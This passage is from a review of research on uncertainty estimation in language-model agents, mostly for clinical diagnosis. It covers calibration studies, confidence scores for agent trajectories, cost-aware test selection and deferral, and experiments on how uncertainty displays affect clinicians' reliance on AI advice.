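Lin and colleagues tested whether an agent's stated confidence is more informative about eventual success than the number of steps it has taken. They ran two experiments, neither with clinical tasks. In one, agents had at most six steps to answer each of 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. In the other, agents had up to 50 steps for each ALFWorld task. At every step, the agent stated the probability that it would eventually succeed. The baseline was a formula that used only the step number and was fitted on past attempts.

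The table gives results for three open-weight models. ECE is calculated over all steps together. The last two columns show average stated confidence minus the success rate for early and late steps, respectively.

| Task and model | Success | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step number | ECE, stated | ECE, step number | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.125 | 0.046 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
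| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | 0.533 | 0.755 | 0.209 | 0.021 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0.293 | 0.768 | 0.650 | 0.009 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

On ALFWorld, the step number was far better than stated confidence on both measures. Successful attempts finish early and failed ones run toward the step limit, so a high step number suggests failure. On HotpotQA, stated confidence ranked outcomes slightly better and was worse calibrated, but neither difference remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. A fourth model, the commercial Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 72% of the same HotpotQA questions correctly. Its stated confidence ranked outcomes clearly better than the step number did, but its ECE was 0.248, twice that of the weaker Qwen model.

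All four models were most overconfident late in the task. Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC of 0.293 means it was usually more confident at steps in failed attempts than at steps in successful ones. The gaps imply that its average confidence rose from roughly 60% to over 80%, while the attempts still running became less likely to succeed.

A single ECE for all steps can hide this pattern. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE for Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged. For Llama-3.1-8B on ALFWorld, it reduced the ECE to below 0.001 by assigning nearly every step a confidence of 11%, the overall success rate across steps, which does not help identify the attempts that will fail. This rate is lower than 32% because failed attempts contribute more steps. An evaluation of a clinical agent should therefore report the gap between confidence and accuracy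 at different stages of the case.

The ALFWorld results also show why an early warning matters. In attempts with an error, the first error came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama-3.1-8B, and the models' stated confidence in that action averaged about 85%. In around six of ten such attempts, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error. But only 10% of Qwen's attempts with an error and 8% of Llama's succeeded, because the agents had used too many steps recovering. A hospital patient may have more or less time than a simulated household task allows, so these rates do not carry over to medicine.

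### Trajectory scores on tool-use tasks

Bouchard and Chauhan compared several kinds of confidence score on 478 non-clinical tasks. The tasks came from the multi-turn part of BFCL-v4, a benchmark of tool calls, and from the retail, airline and telecom parts of τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer and changes records in a database. Five models (GPT-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3) each performed every task once at temperature zero, and the researchers tested how well the scores predicted whether that run succeeded. For the agreement scores, they ran each task three more times at a temperature of 0.7.

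The researchers took the best score of each kind for each combination of model and dataset. The table gives the average and the highest of these AUROCs.

| Kind of score | Extra runs | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the actions | 0 | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| The model's assessment of its own run | 0 | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement on closing messages | 3 | 0.603 | 0.832 |
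| Agreement on the actions taken | 3 | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement on outcomes, judged by another model | 3 | 0.686 | 0.868 |

The averages overstate the performance a user could expect, because nobody using a system would know in advance which score will work best. They also favor kinds of score with more variants to choose from. Agreement on actions had four variants, self-assessment two and judged outcomes one, so the differences among their averages mean little. Self-assessment seems to perform best for the computation it takes, since it needs only one extra model call.

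One of the more reliable agreement scores compares the sets of tools used. If one run on the woman with chest pain uses her record, the X-ray classifier, a D-dimer and a CT scan, and another replaces the CT scan with an ultrasound, the runs share three of five tools and score 0.6. This score ignores what the agent does with each tool, so two runs that use the same tools but order different doses of a drug would score 1. A judge that compares outcomes can detect such a difference, but not whether either outcome is right. When GPT-4o-mini succeeded on only 11% of the telecom tasks, the judge was mostly comparing failed runs with each other, and the AUROC fell to 0.342.

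The performance of token probabilities depended heavily on the rule for combining step scores. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, averaging the scores gave an AUROC of 0.725, while using only the first step gave 0.228. Taking the minimum gave GPT-4o-mini 0.72 on retail tasks but only 0.24 on telecom. Across all models, datasets and rules, 91 of 240 results were below 0.5. Weighted rules modeled on SAUP, a 2025 method that learns how much each step matters, did no better, with the best averaging 0.434 on τ²-bench. These rules were simplified and did not use SAUP's training labels, so they are not a fair test of SAUP.

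Oh and colleagues found similarly weak results for GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on the retail and telecom tasks. Token probabilities and stated confidence, averaged over the steps, had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69. Most of the estimates in both studies are imprecise. In Bouchard and Chauhan's data, a typical AUROC is uncertain by about ±0.10, and some of the recorded failures may have been caused by the simulated customer.

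### Choosing the next question or test

An agent can also use its uncertainty during a case to decide what to find out next. The common approach is to choose the question or test expected to reduce the entropy of the diagnosis most. ACTMED, a related method from *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025), simulates possible results for each test and chooses the test expected to change the probabilities of the diagnoses most.

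The action that reduces entropy most is not always the most useful. Suppose another patient with chest pain has a 0.50 probability of acid reflux, 0.40 of a strained muscle and 0.10 of acute coronary syndrome. The agent can press on the chest, which reproduces the pain only if a muscle is strained, or order a blood test that is positive only in acute coronary syndrome. Missing acute coronary syndrome carries a loss of 20, and any other mistake carries a loss of 1.

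| | Press on the chest | Blood test |
|---|---|---|
| Expected entropy afterwards (nats) | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Expected cost of the best decision afterwards | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Pressing on the chest reduces entropy more because it separates the two most common diagnoses, but if the pain does not return, acute coronary syndrome still has a probability of 17%. The blood test leaves more uncertainty but has a lower expected loss because it rules out the dangerous diagnosis.

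Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction*, built a diagnostic agent, CaRDI, around this idea. It returns a leading diagnosis and a set of alternatives, with a loss of

$$L = \lambda\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{leading diagnosis wrong}\} + (1-\lambda)\,\Omega$$

where $\Omega$ is the share of plausible diagnoses missing from the set, with severe diseases counting more, and $\lambda$ balances the two kinds of error. The agent estimates this loss from its current probabilities. It then adds a safety margin fitted by conformal prediction, because estimates from incomplete evidence tend to be too low. It keeps asking as long as the expected reduction in loss is worth the cost of the questions.

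The main test used 490 synthetic patients from the DDXPlus dataset. The agent began with age, sex and one symptom and could ask about other recorded findings. With Llama-3.1-8B, CaRDI correctly diagnosed 96% of patients after an average of 3.6 questions. The most accurate competing method reached 87% after an average of 4.0 questions. The table shows the results with parts of the system removed.

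| Version | Accuracy | Clinical loss | Severe diseases omitted | Questions | Loss above estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 96.4% | 0.059 | 29.9% | 3.58 | 6.9% |
| Questions chosen by entropy | 96.6% | 0.075 | 39.0% | 3.95 | 9.3% |
| No conformal margin | 96.1% | 0.073 | 36.0% | 3.32 | 37.4% |

Choosing questions by clinical loss reduced the number of severe diseases left off the list but did not improve accuracy, so it cannot explain the lead over other methods. Without the conformal margin, the agent underestimated its loss more often, asked fewer questions and omitted more severe diseases. This is some of the clearest evidence that calibration improves an agent's actions, although real patients' answers are less consistent than database entries.

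*Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) takes a related approach. It trains an agent on whole sequences of tests, so that the agent learns which sequences lead to a correct diagnosis with few unnecessary steps.

The best next action also depends on whether a mistake is reversible. Lin and colleagues recommend comparing the expected outcome of intervening now with that of letting the agent continue. An agent with an 80% chance of being right can safely repeat a blood test, but with the same odds it should not give a clot-dissolving drug without a doctor's approval.

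### Asking for clarification

Matsnev had agents report one number for their confidence in the next action and another for their uncertainty about the request at every step, to separate unclear requests from difficult tasks. An agent had to ask for clarification if its uncertainty about the request reached 0.5.

The tests used online shopping and ALFWorld household tasks, not clinical ones, and important details were removed from half of the requests. For example, a shopping request might omit the color, and a household task might become "put a mug somewhere". The five models were GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B. Separating the two numbers improved the average F1 score for asking at the right time by 0.21 to 0.28 compared with prompts that asked for a single confidence.

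The resulting scores were still low. The average F1 was 0.455 for shopping and 0.68 for household tasks, whereas an agent that always asked for clarification would score 0.667 on both. In shopping, the decision to ask was right 49% of the time on average, about the same as chance. GPT-5.1 recognized about one in ten incomplete shopping requests and about half of the incomplete household requests. In the household tasks, 94% of its questions were justified.

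The extra instructions may also slightly lower the success rate. Averaged over all tasks and models, it was 28.6% when the agent gave a single confidence and did not remember it, 27.8% when it remembered its earlier confidences, and 27.0% when it gave the two separate numbers. GPT-5.1 was overconfident about its actions on every benchmark, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66.

A medical framework called BODHI prompts models to express doubt and seek missing context. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), it raised the rate at which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question from less than 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%. BODHI's developers have tested it only on written cases. These rates also do not measure how often the models ask unnecessary questions when the record is already complete, which would matter to a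 busy doctor.

### Diagnosis in stages

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) is the most widely reported test of clinical reasoning in stages. The researchers gave 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference. Each case moved from a list of possible diagnoses to tests, a final diagnosis and treatment. The models' earlier answers stayed in the conversation, so early mistakes could affect later answers, but the models did not choose what information they received.

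The models did worst at listing possible diagnoses, where they often got more than 80% of the questions at least partly wrong. They did best on the final diagnosis. Mass General Brigham, the hospital system that led the study, says they got it right more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information. Errors in the early list are a problem for agents because that list determines which tests they order.

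The 80% figure partly reflects strict scoring, however. An answer counted as fully correct only if it included every right option and no wrong one. If a model judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the whole question right only about 20% of the time. Each model scored between 81% and 90% on overall accuracy, which gave partial credit. The models also ran with optional reasoning settings off, so they may be capable of better results.

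Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on one answer too early, while doctors keep several possibilities open. Their results are consistent with this, but the study measured accuracy, not the models' confidence. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* also has models give three possible diagnoses first and a final one after the test results.

*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) records an agent's confidence in each diagnosis on its provisional and final lists. Its main score rescales the confidences on each list to add up to 1. An agent that lists three diagnoses at 0.9 each therefore gets the same score as one that lists the same three at 0.3 each. The score measures whether the agent favors the right diagnosis, but not whether its confidence is too high overall. The study also plots average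 unscaled confidence against accuracy for each case, which can reveal general overconfidence.

Wu and Rus come closest to testing an uncertainty score in a clinical agent that gathers its own information. They used the records of 1,834 emergency patients with abdominal pain, each with one of nine diagnoses. Their agent, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, starts with the patient's history and initial measurements and can request 12 kinds of tests. After each result, a separate model, the risk ranker, estimates the chance that the current diagnosis is wrong. It uses the diagnosis probabilities, the number of steps so far, the share of missing results and the agent's own signal that it is ready to stop. The system, CROS, accepts the diagnosis if the estimated risk is low enough. Otherwise it continues testing and defers the case if the risk is still too high at the step limit.

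The risk ranker separated wrong diagnoses from right ones with an AUROC of 0.853, compared with 0.715 for the probability of the leading diagnosis and 0.552 for the agent's stopping signal. The ranker performed worse when the researchers masked diagnostic language in the notes, so some of its performance may come from notes that reveal the diagnosis. The table compares the two ways of stopping on 367 patients.

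| | Agent decides when to stop | CROS decides |
|---|---|---|
| Patients diagnosed without deferral | 100% | 78.8% |
| Wrong diagnoses among them | 30.8% | 16.9% |
| Tests per patient | 1.53 | 0.68 |

CROS would have given a wrong diagnosis to about 13% of all patients and passed 21% to a doctor. That is a large improvement, but the error rate among the patients it diagnosed is still more than three times the 5% allowed when a mistake does 20 times as much harm as a deferral. More testing did not solve this agent's problem, as its error rate rose from 28.3% with the history alone to 34.3% after the full set of tests when Wu and Rus made it continue regardless of confidence.

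CROS can in principle guarantee a maximum error rate and a minimum share of patients diagnosed if the developer fixes the whole stopping rule before looking at the cases used to test it. Wu and Rus had already seen these outcomes while developing the method, so they describe their results as exploratory. When they divided the development cases in 20 ways, CROS met both targets in only six.

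## How an uncertainty signal reaches the agent or the clinician

CROS continues, stops or defers by a fixed rule, but most agents and clinicians have to interpret an uncertainty estimate themselves. If a warning flags 80% of an agent's errors and the doctor corrects half of those, only 40% of the errors are corrected. The way an estimate is presented can therefore matter as much as the method used to compute it.

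### An X-ray classifier's warning to an agent

In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues tested how an agent uses uncertainty from one of its tools, an image classifier. They had trained the classifier on 137,593 chest X-rays to detect eight findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around a lung. They ran it on each X-ray once without dropout to make a prediction, then 30 times with dropout to measure how much its output varied. Using the prediction's distance from 0.5 to detect the classifier's errors gave an AUROC of 0.74. Adding the standard deviation of the dropout outputs raised this to 0.77, a small but statistically clear gain.

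The agent ran on GPT-5.1 and received the classifier's output for 500 patients, each with a short request note that GPT-5.1 had also written. For each finding, the agent either accepted the prediction or escalated it by ordering a check, such as a second reading by a radiologist, an ultrasound or a CT scan. The agent handled every case under four prompts, which differed only in whether they included the dropout signal and whether they gave raw numbers or a yes-or-no warning.

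For the woman with chest pain, the raw version might give a pneumonia probability of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15, along with the lowest, 75th-percentile and highest standard deviations from earlier films. The other version would simply mark the finding "elevated risk". To produce the warning, the researchers fitted a formula on a separate set of labeled films that turned confidence and standard deviation into a probability of error. They then chose the threshold that maximized

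$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

where sensitivity is the share of the classifier's errors that get a warning, and specificity is the share of its correct predictions that do not.

The table gives the agent's results with the dropout signal included. A finding counts as unreliable if its standard deviation is above the median, so half of all findings are unreliable by definition. A confident misdiagnosis is a wrong prediction that the agent accepted.

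| | Raw numbers | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier errors that the agent caught | 63% | 79% |
| Unreliable findings escalated | 66% | 84% |
| Confident misdiagnoses among unreliable findings | 8.5% | 2.7% |

### How much the warning itself contributed

Much of the improvement came from how the information was presented rather than from dropout. Replacing raw numbers with a warning raised the share of errors caught by 16 percentage points with the dropout signal and by 11 points without it. When shown raw numbers, the agent with the dropout signal did no better than someone making the best possible use of the prediction alone.

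Hauke and colleagues conclude that the specialist model should do the numerical reasoning and give the agent a finished decision. This is sound advice for GPT-5.1 with these prompts, but the two presentations differed slightly in the information they contained. The warning was based on thousands of labeled films, whereas the agent with raw numbers was not told how a standard deviation of 0.15 relates to the chance of an error. A calibrated statement such as "this reading has a 30% chance of being wrong" might have worked as well as the warning, but the experiment did not test one.

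The agent followed the warning so closely that it caught errors about as well as the formula behind the warning could, so ordinary software that escalated every marked finding would have done nearly as well. The warning also covers only the image model's errors. If the agent reads the film correctly but gives too much weight to the woman's flight, nothing in this system would detect the mistake.

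The agent made fewer confident misdiagnoses partly because it accepted fewer findings. With raw numbers it accepted 34% of the unreliable findings, and about a quarter of those were wrong. With the warning it accepted 16%, and about a sixth were wrong. If it had instead escalated more findings at random until it accepted 16%, confident misdiagnoses would have fallen from 8.5% to 4.0%. Accepting fewer findings could therefore account for more than three-quarters of the reduction.

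That caution takes clinicians' time. Among unreliable findings, the warning led to about three additional escalations for each misdiagnosis avoided, which is worthwhile if a misdiagnosis does more than three times as much harm as a check. Each film has eight findings, of which four are unreliable on average, and the agent escalated about 3.4 of those four, up from 2.6 without the warning. A second reading could settle several findings at once, but a hospital would probably still send many of its films back to a radiologist. All the films came from one hospital, and no clinicians judged whether the escalations were sensible.

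Another approach is to train the agent to judge its tools. *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (2026) describes a chest X-ray agent that, when its tools conflict, tries trusting one, receives a reward, and gradually learns which to trust for each type of question. This training could teach an agent that a classifier is generally poor at detecting pneumonia, but would not by itself alert it that a particular film is blurred.

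### How readily clinicians follow advice

A clinician can follow wrong advice or reject right advice, and a useful uncertainty signal has to reduce both mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who were wrong adopted the model's right answer 64.3% of the time, and physicians who were right kept their answer 64.6% of the time when the model was wrong.

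By contrast, dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* adopted correct advice in only 10% of the cases where they had been wrong, and kept their own correct answer 86% of the time. A display that makes people more cautious might help the first group but would make little difference to the dermatologists, who mostly ignored the system already.

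This may explain why, in one experiment reviewed in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), people made more accurate decisions when the system appeared more confident than it was. Exaggerated confidence can help people who ignore good advice, but it would be dangerous for physicians who already give up a third of their right answers. In another experiment from the review, showing the model's confidence brought people's trust closer to its actual performance but was not enough to improve the decisions they made with it.

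Training clinicians in AI does not stop wrong suggestions from misleading them. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases with optional help from GPT-4o. Those given suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free ones.

### Overall accuracy, confidence and similar cases

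*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends that clinical systems show how well they performed on past cases similar to the current one. This recommendation is based on an experiment with 272 participants, in which showing the system's accuracy on similar cases improved decisions but stating its overall accuracy did not.

The original study, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), recruited US adults online, rather than clinicians, to guess whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. Each participant made 40 guesses that counted toward a bonus and learned after each one whether it was right. One group had no AI. The other four saw recommendations from a classifier that was right 80% of the time, and three of these groups also saw information about its reliability.

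To calculate accuracy on similar cases, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict where the classifier would make mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups, and the display showed the classifier's accuracy in each group. A hospital version might show that the agent was right about 33 of 40 earlier patients with chest pain and a normal heart tracing.

The classifier made eight errors in the 40 cases. The researchers chose the cases so that the reliability information was misleadingly high for four of these errors and suitably low for the other four. The table gives the odds that participants followed each kind of error, relative to the group that saw only the recommendation.

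| Display | Correct guesses | Errors with high confidence | Errors with low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | |
| Recommendation only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| With overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| With confidence in each case | 82.5% | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| With accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Per-case confidence worked at least as well as accuracy on similar cases, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the similar-case display. Both displays helped participants reject low-confidence errors but made them more likely to follow high-confidence ones. This contradicts the statement in *Beyond Confidence Scores* that the similar-case display was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. That display may have been less harmful than per-case confidence for those errors, but the difference was not statistically significant.

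The gains were also small. The best group got only one more case right out of 40 than it would have by following every recommendation, which would have scored 80%. Doctors might gain less, because they often learn whether a diagnosis was right only weeks later, if at all. But they know far more about their patients than the participants knew about income, which could make them better at recognizing wrong advice.

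### Probabilities and explanations

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested AI advice with and without probabilities on 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student considered 15 patients and divided 100 percentage points among five drug options for each one. The students then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their division. Some saw a single recommendation, and others saw the two leading options with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. Half of each group also saw an explanation.

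GPT-4o's recommendation was right about 73% of the time. The table gives students' average probability for the right drug after they saw the advice.

| Advice | GPT-4o right | GPT-4o wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Two options with probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |
| One recommendation, explained | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% |
| Two options with probabilities, explained | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% |

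Khanna and colleagues conclude that showing probabilities made explanations more harmful. When GPT-4o was wrong, an explanation lowered accuracy by 6.6 points for students who saw probabilities, compared with 3.1 points for those who saw one recommendation. But students who saw probabilities resisted wrong advice better with or without an explanation, and their higher accuracy without one left more room for a drop.

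Probabilities also made students less willing to accept correct advice, and when the advice came without explanations, the two effects almost canceled out. If both effects stayed the same size, probabilities would improve overall accuracy only when more than about 30% of the advice was wrong. Some of the benefit may have come from seeing a second drug, which was sometimes the right one, rather than from the expression of doubt. The study lists 516 wrong recommendations in the probability format in one table and 649 in another, so its figures need some caution.

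Explanations most harmed students who had been right at first. When GPT-4o gave them wrong advice, they assigned the right drug an average of 35.7% without an explanation and 21.3% with one. A language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so the quality of an explanation is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, primary care physicians and members of the public diagnosed skin conditions from images with the help of a model's prediction. According to Digital Health Insights, the prediction came alone, with a written explanation, or with pictures of similar conditions. Clinicians did best with the prediction alone, as HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports, and written explanations increased people's confidence even when the model was wrong.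 If an agent attaches a long rationale to an estimate of 80% confidence, the rationale may therefore undo the caution that the number was meant to encourage.

### A rating from other models

Physicians benefited from a simpler display in a randomized trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI evaluated six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, yellow or green light. The rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

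Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored diagnostic reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher for physicians who saw the ratings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most direct evidence among these studies that an uncertainty display can improve physicians' reasoning about a language model's advice.

The trial does not separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the case-by-case rating, although the experiment on guessing incomes suggests that the rating had the larger effect. The conditions also favored the warnings. Half of the recommendations contained errors, far more than a hospital would accept, so warnings had many chances to help. The researchers had inserted these errors, so the other models had no particular reason to share them. When models make mistakes on their own, they often make the same ones, and the light could then be green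 when the advice is wrong.

### Hiding doubtful predictions

A system can defer a case to the clinician instead of displaying its uncertainty. Calculations of the benefit usually assume that the clinician will then decide as they would have without the system. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

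Each clinician assessed nine patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinician judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were contributing, and chose treatments. Clinicians assessed the first three patients without AI. For the other six, one group saw all of an AI model's predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that the researchers had selected because they were mostly wrong. The table gives diagnostic results for those conditions only.

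| | Accuracy | False positives | Missed diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 27% | 39% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 56% | 43% | 44% |
| Wrong predictions hidden | 64% | 21% | 46% |

Hiding the wrong predictions restored most of the lost accuracy, but clinicians still made different decisions than they had without AI. In relative terms, they missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more necessary treatments, though only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so practice or fatigue may have contributed to the difference.

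Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction for a disease as evidence against it, even though they had to pass a check that they understood the message. They may also have concentrated on the diseases for which they saw a prediction. If an agent gave the woman with chest pain a high probability of embolism and deferred on pneumonia, her doctor might pay too little attention to pneumonia. A message such as "not assessed: pneumonia remains possible" might reduce this risk, though the study did not test one.

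The result also affects the cost-based deferral rule, which needs the clinician's error rate on deferred cases. A hospital should measure that rate with the deferral message in place, because the rate from ordinary practice may be too low. The study's results are also optimistic because the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. A real system would hide some good predictions and show some bad ones.

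### Prediction sets and uncertainty maps

There is much less evidence on how doctors use prediction sets. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that the best way for an expert to use such a set is not well defined, and that it is unclear how these sets affect decisions compared with other displays.

*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for images of cervical cells with the sets of labels that several experts had given the same images. The prediction sets reliably contained the right class but often included unlikely classes too. A doctor might order needless tests to rule these out, or learn to ignore the sets. The study did not measure how the sets affected anyone's decisions.

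For images, a system can also show where it is uncertain. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines a model had drawn on MRI scans, with and without uncertainty information. With the uncertainty information, their trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. Higher trust is desirable only if physicians still notice bad outlines. The faster reviews could mean they checked the right areas first, or that they checked less carefully.

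Radiologists also differ in what they want to see. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists generally considered both a heatmap of suspicious areas and a confidence level essential, but one with 13 years of experience was mainly interested in the heatmap. These preferences are not evidence that a display improves decisions, and some of the radiologists asked for the kind of written explanation that misled people in the experiments above.

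### The workload caused by warnings

Most of these studies measured accuracy or trust, and few measured the work a warning creates. That work depends heavily on how often the agent is wrong, just as the meaning of a high D-dimer depends on how common embolism is.

The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases at three error rates if a warning catches 80% of errors and also flags 30% of correct advice. The last column gives the harm avoided minus the burden of the checks, with the burden of one check as the unit. It assumes that the harm from an error is 20 times the burden of a check and that checking a wrong answer always corrects it.

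| Agent's error rate | Warnings | Errors caught | Warnings that are right | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 160 | 40% | 2,800 |
| 5% | 325 | 40 | 12% | 475 |
| 1% | 305 | 8 | 3% | −145 |

The number of warnings hardly falls as the agent improves, because most of them concern correct advice. At an error rate of 5%, a doctor who takes five minutes to check each warning would spend 27 hours on checks per 1,000 cases and find nothing wrong in seven out of eight. Doctors who see so many false alarms may start to dismiss warnings, which would lower the benefit further.

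A hospital that installs a more accurate agent should therefore choose a new warning threshold, even if the uncertainty score ranks errors as well as before. At an error rate of 1%, a stricter threshold that caught half the errors and flagged 5% of correct advice would produce about 55 warnings in 1,000 cases. It would catch five errors instead of eight, but its net benefit would be about 45 instead of −145.
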